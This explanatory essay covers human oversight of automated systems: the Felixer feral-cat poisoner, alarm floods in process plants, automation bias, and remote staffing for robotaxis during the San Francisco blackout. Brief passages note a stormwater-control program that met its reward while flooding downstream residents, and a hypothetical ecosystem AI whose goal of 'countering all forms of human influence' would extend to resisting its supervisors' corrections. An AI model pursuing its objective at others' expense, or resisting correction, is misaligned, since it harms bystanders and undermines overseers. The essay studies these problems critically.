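Felixer is an Australian device that kills feral cats, which prey on native animals. According to PestSmart, older units recognise a cat with rangefinder sensors, and newer ones use a camera-based AI system together with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The device sprays a passing cat with gel containing 8 milligrams of the poison 1080, which the cat swallows when it grooms itself. A cat walks past in moments, so a person has no time to approve each spraying, and nobody can take the poison back afterwards.

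Felixer sprays feral cats with poison, and people oversee it before and after the spraying. WAFCWG, a feral-cat working group in Western Australia, reports that more than 180 units are in use and that managers first test the device at each location in photo-only mode, without poison. Felixer photographs every animal that crosses its beams, so managers can check what it identified as a target. It holds 20 doses, which limits the damage a faulty unit could do before someone has to reload it.

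Felixer, an unsupervised device that poisons feral cats, has good published error rates for non-target animals. Scimex's *Felixer, the grooming trap, works to control feral cats* summarises a South Australian trial in which the device did not fire at any of 1,024 non-target objects. In Western Australia, DBCA, the state's conservation department, found no errors in 868 detections of numbats and 503 of chuditch, both small native marsupials. If the detections were independent, the numbat result would still be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.35%, or one in 290. DBCA also found that Felixer identified cats as targets at rates of only 31% and 42%. Missing a cat is the safer error because the cat may come back, whereas poisoning a numbat is irreversible.

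These results hold only for places with similar animals. *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?* (Rickards, Read and colleagues, 2022) considers animals such as the Tasmanian devil. It recommends surveying the species at a site before using the device, choosing the season carefully because young animals are more susceptible, and testing any AI version on devils and other non-target species. Felixer can meet the conditions for effective oversight if managers do this work and look at the photographs, but it is unsupervised at a new site if they skip these steps, even with the same settings.

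### A machine that manages an ecosystem

*Designing Autonomy* (Cantrell, Martin and Ellis, 2017) is a thought experiment about a "wildness creator", an AI system that would control equipment across a landscape and learn for itself how to keep it wild, perhaps by redirecting water or removing invasive species. Cantrell told Yong in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for The Atlantic, that the three weren't recommending it. Ellis was interested in whether a machine might find ways of protecting nature that would never occur to people.

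*Cultivated Wildness* (Zhang and Cantrell, 2023) gives a modest example of an unexpected strategy, found by a program that learned to control the valves of two stormwater ponds in a simulation based on Norfolk, Virginia. Its designers rewarded it for preventing flooding and for keeping the ponds at a chosen depth. After rain, it repeatedly opened and closed the valves to let out a little water at a time, which kept the ponds at the right depth and total flooding under a threshold. Zhang and Cantrell see this as a promising new way to manage stormwater, but it caused minor floods downstream, and people living there might disagree.

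The strategy was surprising, but people could understand it once they looked at it. Some learned strategies are even easier to recognise. In *Pretty darn good control* (2023), a program that learned to manage a simulated fishery did better than both standard kinds of policy. Its policy resembled one of them, which leaves a fixed quantity of fish uncaught, except that the quantity varied with the stocks of other species.

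The wildness creator would be much harder to supervise because the places it makes, as Zhang and Cantrell describe them, are beyond human comprehension. Ecosystems usually change slowly, so a supervisor might have years to respond, but that doesn't help if they can never finish diagnosing the problem. A supervisor who can't tell a good strategy from a harmful one won't know when to use the off switch.

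The machine's purpose is another obstacle. Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *Designing Autonomy* (2017), a blog review, objects that the proposal specifies neither the goal nor the limits. It asks whether the machine could cull a species that had become too common. The design does call for "countering all forms of human influence", which, taken literally, would include a supervisor's attempts to correct it. Galaz and Mouazen's published reply, *‘New Wilderness’ Requires Algorithmic Transparency* (2018), calls for openness about the algorithms in such systems. Openness would help people understand the machine, but they would still have to agree on what it should protect.

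### Are rules set in advance enough?

People could argue that choosing the rules is all the oversight such systems need. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a person can control an outcome without being close to it in time or space. A committee that sets a flood barrier's closing level can consult experts, test the rule and publish it, which an operator can't do during a storm at night. Rules also work when a process moves too fast for anyone to intervene.

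Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a supervisor's effort is more useful in planning beforehand and learning afterwards than in monitoring. They follow Sheridan in dividing the supervisor's job into planning, instructing the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the results. People find monitoring the hardest of these to do well for long, and close monitoring also defeats the purpose of automating the work.

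Even so, Baum and colleagues want advance rules to complement live supervision. Some of their rules specify when the machine must hand a decision to a person, and people later inspect the record and revise the rules. Baum and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week most of them go to students she has a duty to supervise. The stormwater program raises the same problem, since each release is small and people can see who is harmed only by looking at the pattern of releases.

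Rules chosen in advance fail when conditions go outside the range their designers foresaw. The tank's safety trigger was set correctly for water rising at 2 cm a minute, but not for water rising at 4 cm a minute. A Felixer tested among numbats may not be safe to use among Tasmanian devils. The controller still follows its rules correctly in such cases, so its behaviour may not look faulty. Requiring it to ask for help when uncertain catches some of these cases, but misses those where it is confident and wrong, as a classifier that relies on snow can be.

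Rules set in advance are enough only within a range of conditions that someone has tested, and only if someone would find out that the system had left that range. Felixer's photo-only trials provide this testing at each new site. Designers can also keep difficult conditions out. For example, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles that can't deal safely with cyclists.

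An alert must also come early enough for the operator to act on it. Suppose the tank's controller tries to correct the fault automatically for 5 minutes and then alerts the operator, who notices at once. The operator needs 8 minutes to diagnose the fault, open the valve and wait for it to work, but only 5 remain. The controller would have to send the alert within the first 2 minutes.

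## Why people find reliable automation hard to supervise

An alert that arrives in time is useful only if the operator is ready to act on it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation itself makes operators less ready. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about process plants, where engineers had automated normal running and relied on people when something went wrong. Her argument has four premises:

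1. Automation leaves people with two jobs, monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.
2. People are bad at monitoring for events that rarely happen.
3. Skills and knowledge fade when people don't use them.
4. People have to take over when the process is behaving abnormally, which is when it is hardest to control.

If all four hold, automation can make operators' work more demanding while leaving them less able to do it. This can happen even when the machine works well, and the difficulty can grow as the automation improves, because a more reliable controller gives its supervisor less to notice and fewer chances to practise.

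### The work that automation leaves behind

Designers who see operators as unreliable tend to automate everything they can. Operators keep the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which Bainbridge calls an arbitrary collection. They also have to check a machine that the company installed because it does the job better than they do. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

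Bainbridge accepts automating the takeover for some processes. A plant that is simple and cheap to shut down should shut itself down. If a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough, and if that failure would be unacceptable, a company that can't provide such a response shouldn't build the plant. But shutting down is not always safe or affordable. A water network, for example, has to keep supplying a city, so someone has to keep it stable while engineers look for the fault.

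### Watching for rare events

Bainbridge relies on laboratory studies of vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention to something that seldom changes. She concludes that when very little happens on a display, even a highly motivated person can't watch it effectively for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour limit therefore applies better to a quiet night shift than to a busy control room.

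Drivers of partly automated cars have a similar job, but the evidence about them is less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that earlier studies conflict on how demanding drivers find partly automated driving, though some showed that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on.

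Alarms can monitor readings all night, and Bainbridge agrees that plants need them, but someone still has to notice when the alarm system itself stops working. A good controller can also keep a developing fault from setting off an alarm. Suppose a tank starts to leak slowly. The level controller opens the inlet valve a little further to make up the loss, which keeps the level at its setpoint, so the level alarm doesn't sound. If the valve starts 40% open and has to open by one more percentage point each minute, it will be fully open after an hour. The level begins to fall only then, when the operator has no spare inlet flow to correct it with.

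An alarm on the valve's position, set at 60%, would have sounded 40 minutes earlier. Bainbridge recommends this kind of monitoring, in which the automatic system checks for unusual movements as well as values outside their limits. It is a good way to detect the leak, but it adds another alarm.

### Practice and simulators

An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge argues that someone who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again, because people lose their sense of how much to adjust and when if they don't practice. When they take over from the automation, they may make the process swing and be unable to tell whether the fault or their own corrections are the cause.

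Operators' knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The operators at Yokkaichi who could judge the AI's valve positions had likewise learned their skills through manual control.

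Practice can preserve some of this skill. Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift or, where that is impossible, having them practice on a simulator. A very simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but fast and accurate reactions need one that closely imitates the real plant. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so trainers also have to teach general ways of solving problems. Practice therefore only weakens the third premise. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest spending on training.

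### Taking over in the middle of a fault

A skilled operator still needs an up-to-date understanding of the process. Researchers call this situation awareness, and it includes seeing what is happening, grasping what it means and anticipating what will come next. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way.

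An experiment published in 1995 tested how people performed when automation failed during a navigation task. Participants had been working with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to make or recommend decisions. After the failure, those with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions. Participants who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. The researchers thought the loss most likely came from switching from actively working on a problem to passively receiving answers.

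A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and is positive if a measure rose with the degree of automation and negative if it fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
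| Performance after people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Bainbridge's argument predicts this pattern, but the results behind the averages vary widely. Five of the 11 experiments on awareness showed a loss, four showed no effect and two showed a gain. One exception was *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), in which 30 people did a simulated control task. Their awareness tended to improve with more automation, although they also found the work harder. The correlations also describe only the direction of an effect, so they can't show how much worse a takeover becomes.

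The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. The correlation there was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a takeover, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a takeover. The second correlation gives some support to keeping people involved in choosing actions wherever they may have to take over.

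Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ in kind from simple systems. Experienced operators have colleagues, procedures and years of knowledge that students in a laboratory lack. But their skills can also fade over a much longer period than an experiment lasts, so the laboratory results could underestimate or overestimate their performance.

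More recent experiments have used realistic control rooms. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 people deal with faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with an AI system that identified the problem and recommended steps. They report lower perceived workload and better situation awareness with the AI support. This suggests that help designed for abnormal conditions can improve awareness, at least in the situations tested. The study doesn't show how well the people who had the AI support would have managed if it had failed.

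For electricity grids, even the benefits of assistance systems are hard to establish. *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*, a 2026 paper on grid control rooms, finds no standard method for evaluating the systems that operators already use.

### Fewer takeovers or better ones

Reliable automation may still reduce total harm even if operators do worse when they have to take over. Operators running a plant by hand might face 10 serious upsets a year and mishandle 5% of them, causing an average of 0.5 accidents a year. If automation prevents nine of those upsets but the operators, now out of practice, are six times as likely to mishandle the remaining one (30%), the average falls to 0.3 accidents a year.

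The conclusion depends on which upsets remain. If the automation handles the easy ones and leaves those that do twice as much damage, the expected harm equals 0.6 accidents of the old severity, and manual operation was better. Training could reverse the result again. If operators mishandled only 10% of the remaining upsets, the expected harm would fall to 0.2, even at double the damage.

Bainbridge's argument concerns what companies owe the people they leave in charge. She doesn't claim that automation makes plants more dangerous overall, which is the claim this objection defeats. A company can't infer from a low accident rate that its operators are ready, because good automation keeps the rate low whether they are ready or not.

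### How more sensors produce more alarms

If people can't watch continuously, alarms have to direct their attention, which works only if they have time to read them. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects targets for one operator's console in a large plant. It takes them from two widely used references, the American alarm system standard ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that use engineering equipment. The guide's fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024).

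| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in 10 minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

At the average alarm rate, an operator has about 10 minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. An alarm flood starts when more than 10 alarms occur in 10 minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in 10 minutes.

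The limit of 10 has some support from observation. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes a study that used video of operators in simulator training to estimate that they needed about 49 seconds per alarm. If operators should be busy no more than 80% of the time, they need about a minute per alarm.

Reising and Montgomery also compared 37 real consoles, mostly in North American refineries and petrochemical plants, with the EEMUA targets. About a third met the target for normal operation. Only two came close to the limit for upsets, and 24 had at least one 10-minute period with more than 100 alarms. The participating companies acknowledged that their better consoles were over-represented, so typical performance was probably worse. These figures are two decades old and can't describe plants today, but they show that many companies met the target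 for average alarm rates far more easily than the limit for peaks.

Pervasive sensing makes both targets harder to meet. If a site has 500 sensors, each with a high and a low alarm, and each alarm goes off needlessly once a month, the operator gets 1,000 needless alarms a month, or about one every 43 minutes. With 5,000 such sensors, the operator gets about 2.3 needless alarms every 10 minutes, which is in the "poor" category even when nothing has gone wrong.

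A real fault also multiplies alarms, because many sensors detect the same event. If a cooling pump stops, 40 temperature sensors downstream may all report it within a few minutes. Adding an alarm to a modern control system also costs almost nothing, so engineers have little reason to leave one out. PECM's trade-press article *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods* describes alarm systems that grow until the volume of alarms in bad conditions itself causes failures.

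False alarms burden operators beyond the time it takes to silence them. *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory*, a 2025 study of nuclear power plant operators, describes how false alarms make them work harder to judge whether each signal is genuine and urgent, which adds to their anxiety and makes it easier to miss an important one.

### The Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Staff spent the next five hours trying to stabilise one of them. A valve that should have let liquid out of a distillation column was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Operators kept feeding the column, and it overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A corroded pipe there broke under the load, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people had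 minor injuries.

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. At 49 seconds per alarm, two people sharing the work would have needed almost two hours. Spread over 30 days, though, those alarms add only 0.06 to the refinery's average number of alarms per 10 minutes. Those 11 minutes alone would not have exceeded the target for time in flood either, since 1% of a month is more than seven hours.

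*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, reports that an excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. Fewer alarms would not have corrected the false valve reading or repaired the pipe. The summary also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down.

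Even so, the operators had hours to find the problem. HSE notes that their screens gave no overview of the process. A display comparing the flow into the column with the flow out would have revealed that liquid was collecting somewhere, whatever the valve indicator showed. Without one, the operators had to work out the plant's state from separate readings and a growing stream of alarms. The case fits Bainbridge's fourth premise well, since the operators had the most to do when the plant was hardest to understand. It is weaker evidence for the second, because they knew from the start that something was wrong.

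### What grouping and suppression hide

Plants usually reduce alarms by reviewing them one at a time and recording why each exists, a process engineers call alarm rationalisation. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests that existing plants with acceptable systems start with the few alarms that repeat most often, which can make up much of the total. In a student dissertation on a site that had never managed its alarms, Snelgar estimated that fixing the worst alarms could cut the alarm rate by 40%.

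Removing needless alarms does little to reduce the burst of alarms that follows a real fault, because each alarm in the burst may be valid. Engineers reduce these bursts by grouping or suppressing alarms. Grouping replaces the 40 temperature alarms after a pump failure with one message that cooling has been lost. Suppression stops an alarm from reaching the operator while its cause is still present, for example by silencing the low-flow alarm on a pump that staff have switched off for repair. Operators can also "shelve" a nuisance alarm for a limited time.

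Each method assumes that someone knows what the hidden alarms mean. If a fire starts near one of the 40 sensors while the cooling is off, its temperature alarm is already part of the group, so the operator may see nothing new. A low-flow alarm that stays suppressed after the pump returns to service will not sound at the next failure. Designers can reduce these risks by letting operators open a group and see its members, releasing suppressed alarms automatically when conditions change, and sounding a new alarm if one reading moves differently from the rest. These measures work for combinations of faults that the designers foresaw.

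The number of alarms is an incomplete measure of an alarm system's quality, because a console could meet every numerical target by hiding the alarms that matter. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* recommends also checking whether the high-priority alarms help the operator understand the situation.

Researchers are also trying to adjust alarms to the person watching. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (2025) tested a system that used participants' gaze to acknowledge alarms automatically. Participants had to keep a simulated tank between 20% and 60% full while predicting alarms elsewhere in the plant. The version of the method affected how usable they found it, while their control of the tank varied with the type of scenario. Looking at a reading is weak evidence that someone has understood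 it, as Bainbridge's example of copying down numbers suggests.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, looked for warning signs in the records that control systems already keep. Their 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, worked in four groups with increasing support. The first group had none, the second had rationalised alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had AI advice as well. In the hardest scenario, which included an alarm flood, participants had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a field worker repaired its cooling. Some of the behavioural records, which include data such as reaction times and acknowledged alarms, helped predict whether a person would respond correctly. Such a measure could warn a shift manager that an operator is falling behind, though experienced crews may show different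 signs of trouble from students.

### Automation bias and reasonable trust

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking other available evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. An operator makes an error of omission by ignoring a rising pressure gauge because no alarm has sounded. An operator makes an error of commission by closing a valve because a program recommends it, even though the gauges show that it should stay open. *Automation*, a NASA report on decision aids, notes that organisations introduced such aids explicitly to reduce human error.

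Agreeing with a machine that is usually right is not a bias in itself. Suppose a diagnostic program and an experienced operator must each decide which of two faults has occurred. The program is right 98% of the time and the operator 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 11.6% of all cases, with the program right in 9.8% and the operator right in 1.8%. When they disagree, then, the program is right about 84% of the time. An operator who knows these figures and nothing else has good reason to accept the program's answer.

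With these figures, however, overruling the program is better if wrongly accepting its answer would do more than about 5.4 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it. An unnecessary shutdown may lose a few hours of production, while an overheated reactor may destroy the plant. Reasonable trust therefore depends on the consequences and on any other evidence, such as a gauge that contradicts the program, whereas a biased operator accepts the answer without looking at the gauge.

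Time pressure makes it harder to tell bias from reasonable reliance on the program. An operator with 30 seconds to respond may have no time to check anything, so accepting the program's answer may be the best available choice. The fault then lies with whoever designed a job in which checking was impossible. A company that blames the operator's bias will probably respond with more training, which won't give the next operator any more time.

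Planting known errors among a machine's recommendations can show whether operators check them, but Bainbridge warns that deliberately making a computer fail more often would teach operators to distrust it. Trainers can avoid this by planting the errors in simulator sessions, although operators who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than they do on an ordinary night shift.

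## How many machines one person can supervise

Problems of attention and practice arise even when a person supervises a single process. Companies that run fleets of similar machines want each person to supervise many of them, because much of the labour saving depends on it. The supervision ratio is the number of machines per supervisor on duty. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) notes that no jurisdiction requires one remote operator per driverless vehicle. Companies may never choose a one-to-one ratio, since its only saving over a driver in the vehicle would be lower wages.

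### Fan-out

Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time, NT, is how long a robot can run without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction effort, IE, is roughly the time a person needs to deal with it. Each robot takes up a fraction IE / (IE + NT) of the person's time, and the person has no time left when these fractions add up to 1. Therefore

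fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE

A robot that runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention takes a tenth of a person's time, so one person can operate ten. An ordinary car needs almost constant attention, so a driver can manage only one. At the other extreme, Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* describes a factory robot that takes a day to set up and then runs for days or months.

Neglect time and interaction time are both hard to measure. Neglect time falls as the task gets harder. Olsen and Wood first estimated it by leaving simulated robots alone until they got stuck, but this overestimated how long people would leave them, because users stepped in early when they saw trouble coming or didn't trust the robot. Interaction time covers choosing which robot to help, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two steps take longer as the fleet grows,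 so adding robots lowers the number a person can handle. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight in Olsen and Wood's simulated search tasks, though other tasks have other limits.

One person can support far more vehicles by answering occasional questions than by driving them remotely. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulated remotely driven trucks and found that completing every trip with almost no waiting took about 0.6 operators per truck, or fewer than two trucks per person.

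Fan-out is a maximum, and a person working at that limit has no time for an emergency. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence in simulations that operators may be more effective below full capacity. The formula also doesn't account for several machines needing help at once.

### Counting requests

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, deals with that problem. If N machines each send r requests an hour, and each request takes h hours of a person's time, the average number of people kept busy is

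N × r × h

Suppose a company has 3,000 robotaxis and 70 staff on duty. Each car sends a request once every two hours, and each request takes one minute to handle. These request rates are illustrative. The staff receive 1,500 requests an hour, which keep 25 of them busy on average. If the requests are independent, the number of busy staff will vary around 25 with a standard deviation of about 5, so all 70 would practically never be busy at once.

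Now suppose something happens in one city and 800 of the cars start sending a request every five minutes. Those cars send 9,600 requests an hour and the other 2,200 cars send 1,100, for a total of 10,700. The 70 staff can answer only 4,200, so the backlog grows by 6,500 an hour, and the company would need 179 people to keep up. The shortage would not show up in a daily average, because over a day with one such hour the cars would send about 1,880 requests an hour, enough work for only 31 people.

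The backlog would not grow at that rate for long, because a car waiting for an answer sends no new requests. If staff answer in order of arrival, the delay settles at about 10 minutes. By then roughly 530 of the 800 cars are standing still at any moment, and cars in other cities wait just as long because they share the same staff.

In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) base staffing on the chance that demand will exceed capacity. They model a remote centre in which one car's request creates a large batch of small tasks for many people. Even so, they find such a centre much more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car. A blackout instead creates a batch of requests from hundreds of cars that need help for the same reason.

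### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, a robotaxi company, had about 1,000 cars in the city. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

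Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that some lights had failed by noon, but that the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual. Answers slowed, and some cars waited for them at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and began parking cars or recalling them to its depots. Mission Local (2025) reported that the company announced the suspension a little after 7 pm.

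Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest workers had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as congestion. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure is for stops, and one car could stop several times.

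*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension, so stopping the service did not clear the streets at once. SFMTA concedes that it can't fully separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the blackout in its records.

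The blackout also overloaded a second queue, Waymo's hotline for first responders. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. This delayed reports of streets blocked by the waiting cars.

Waymo has not published how many requests came in or how many staff were answering them, so outsiders can't tell how much of the trouble came from having too few people and how much from poor organisation. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suspected poor organisation. He notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. Responding to a car stuck behind another achieves nothing until someone frees the car in front. A good queueing system would deal with the front car first, which requires treating the fleet as one system.

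Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right about the decision to keep the service running, but the rule that made the cars wait was part of the software. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said the situation was not exceptional. "California loses power all the time," she told Axios in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

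Waymo had nearly an hour between the surge in requests and the suspension. In the worked example, most of the backlog builds up within the first 15 minutes, so the company would have had to take cars off the road almost as soon as requests rose. It has since added an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more information, so they send fewer requests.

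Marking a region uses a supervisor's time efficiently because one command reaches hundreds of cars. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) recommends the same approach for groups of robots, for the same reason. In the example, 70 people could keep up only if marking the region prevented about two-thirds of the affected cars' requests. However, a mistaken command would affect every car in the region.

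At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and described a system for handling the most urgent problems first. But SFCTA, the county transport authority, reports that the company would not disclose its ratio of remote staff to vehicles or say when it would increase its capacity. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and exercises to test them. From July 2026, a state law also required companies to let first responders reach a person on a phone hotline within 30 seconds. This requirement does not cover requests for help from the cars themselves.

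Later events had different causes. Over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). On 18 November, several got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 am (The Machine Record, 2026, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Taking cars off the road early works for many kinds of event, unlike marking a blackout, which helps only with dark traffic lights.

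### What the companies disclose

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person. The ratio would have been lower counting only cars on the road, whenever some were parked. But staff may answer only the types of request they are certified for, so fewer than 70 could have helped with any particular problem. The fleet has expanded since then, and by August it served 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

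In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. His office published the findings in March as *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, a figure needed to check whether staffing is adequate. The table combines the findings with details from the companies' letters.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | One-way network delay (milliseconds) |
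|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | Michigan | 100–140, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | Nevada | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it |
| Nuro | Give limited guidance | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
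| Waymo | Give advice | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Give guidance or suggest a path | United States | 333 at worst |

Waymo also has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company says it has used the tool only in training.

Network delay includes only the time a message takes to travel. Markey had also asked how long a car waits for a person to reply. Waymo answered that a reply takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone replies. An average over ordinary days is a poor guide to waits during a blackout. The extra tenth of a second it takes to reach the Philippines matters for remote driving, where conditions can change that fast, but it makes no practical difference to a car that has been standing at a junction for 10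 minutes.

Markey also criticises Waymo because its overseas staff, about half the total, need a local driving licence but not an American one. All the companies told him that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. Yet federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Nobody has shown that the worker's location or licence played a part. But a car's ability to reject advice is an imperfect safeguard, and staff rushing through a backlog will probably give more bad advice.

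The supervision ratio may matter less than what a vehicle does when no supervisor responds. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), an Aurora truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the road. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and can offer fewer robotaxis, add staff or transfer work to another centre. These are the companies' own descriptions. A blocked or flooded road may leave a vehicle nowhere to pull over.

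### Tractors, buildings and solar farms

The arithmetic is the same for any fleet of remotely supervised machines, but the consequences depend on how long each machine can safely wait. If one event makes N machines need help, each takes h minutes of a person's time and none can wait longer than T minutes, the company needs at least

N × h / T

people. For 800 robotaxis that need one minute each, a limit of two minutes requires 400 people. If the cars could pull over and wait safely for an hour, 14 would be enough.

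A driverless tractor that needs help can usually wait for it, because it stops in a field away from traffic and the main loss is working time. One person could therefore supervise many tractors, even if a dust storm or a loss of satellite positioning stopped them all at once. That number falls during a harvest, when rain may be a few hours away and every farmer in the district wants their machines restarted first.

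Buildings warm up and cool down slowly, and conventional controls can take over from a remote or AI system, so a supervisor may have hours to respond. But diagnosing a fault in a cooling plant takes much longer than confirming that a junction is clear. If a heatwave causes problems in 800 buildings, each needs 30 minutes of attention and all must be dealt with within four hours, the company needs 100 people. It should also decide beforehand which buildings come first, since a hospital can't wait as long as an office.

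A disturbance on the power grid can affect many solar farms at once, and the first response has to be automatic, as it is for protective relays. People then decide which farms to reconnect and in what order. A farm can usually stay disconnected safely, but the grid may need its power, so the time people have to decide depends on how much spare generation is available elsewhere.

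## When the measurements are wrong or missing

An operator deciding which solar farms to reconnect relies on readings from each farm, and so do the automatic controllers that disconnected them. Such readings can go wrong in five ways, shown here for a greenhouse heater set to 65°F.

| Failure | Example | What the controller does | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or drifting sensor | The sensor gradually comes to read 5°F too warm | Holds the air 5°F too cold | A steady 65°F |
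| Good sensor in the wrong place | The sensor hangs beside the heater | Turns the heater off while the far end is still cold | A correct reading for one warm spot |
| Proxy that parts from what matters | The air is warm but the soil is too cold for the roots | Holds the air at 65°F | A target met |
| Lost communication | The link to the sensor fails | Uses the last value or switches to a preset state | A frozen number, a blank or an error message |
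| Deliberate falsification | Someone feeds in false temperatures | Responds to the false temperatures | Whatever that person wants the screen to show |

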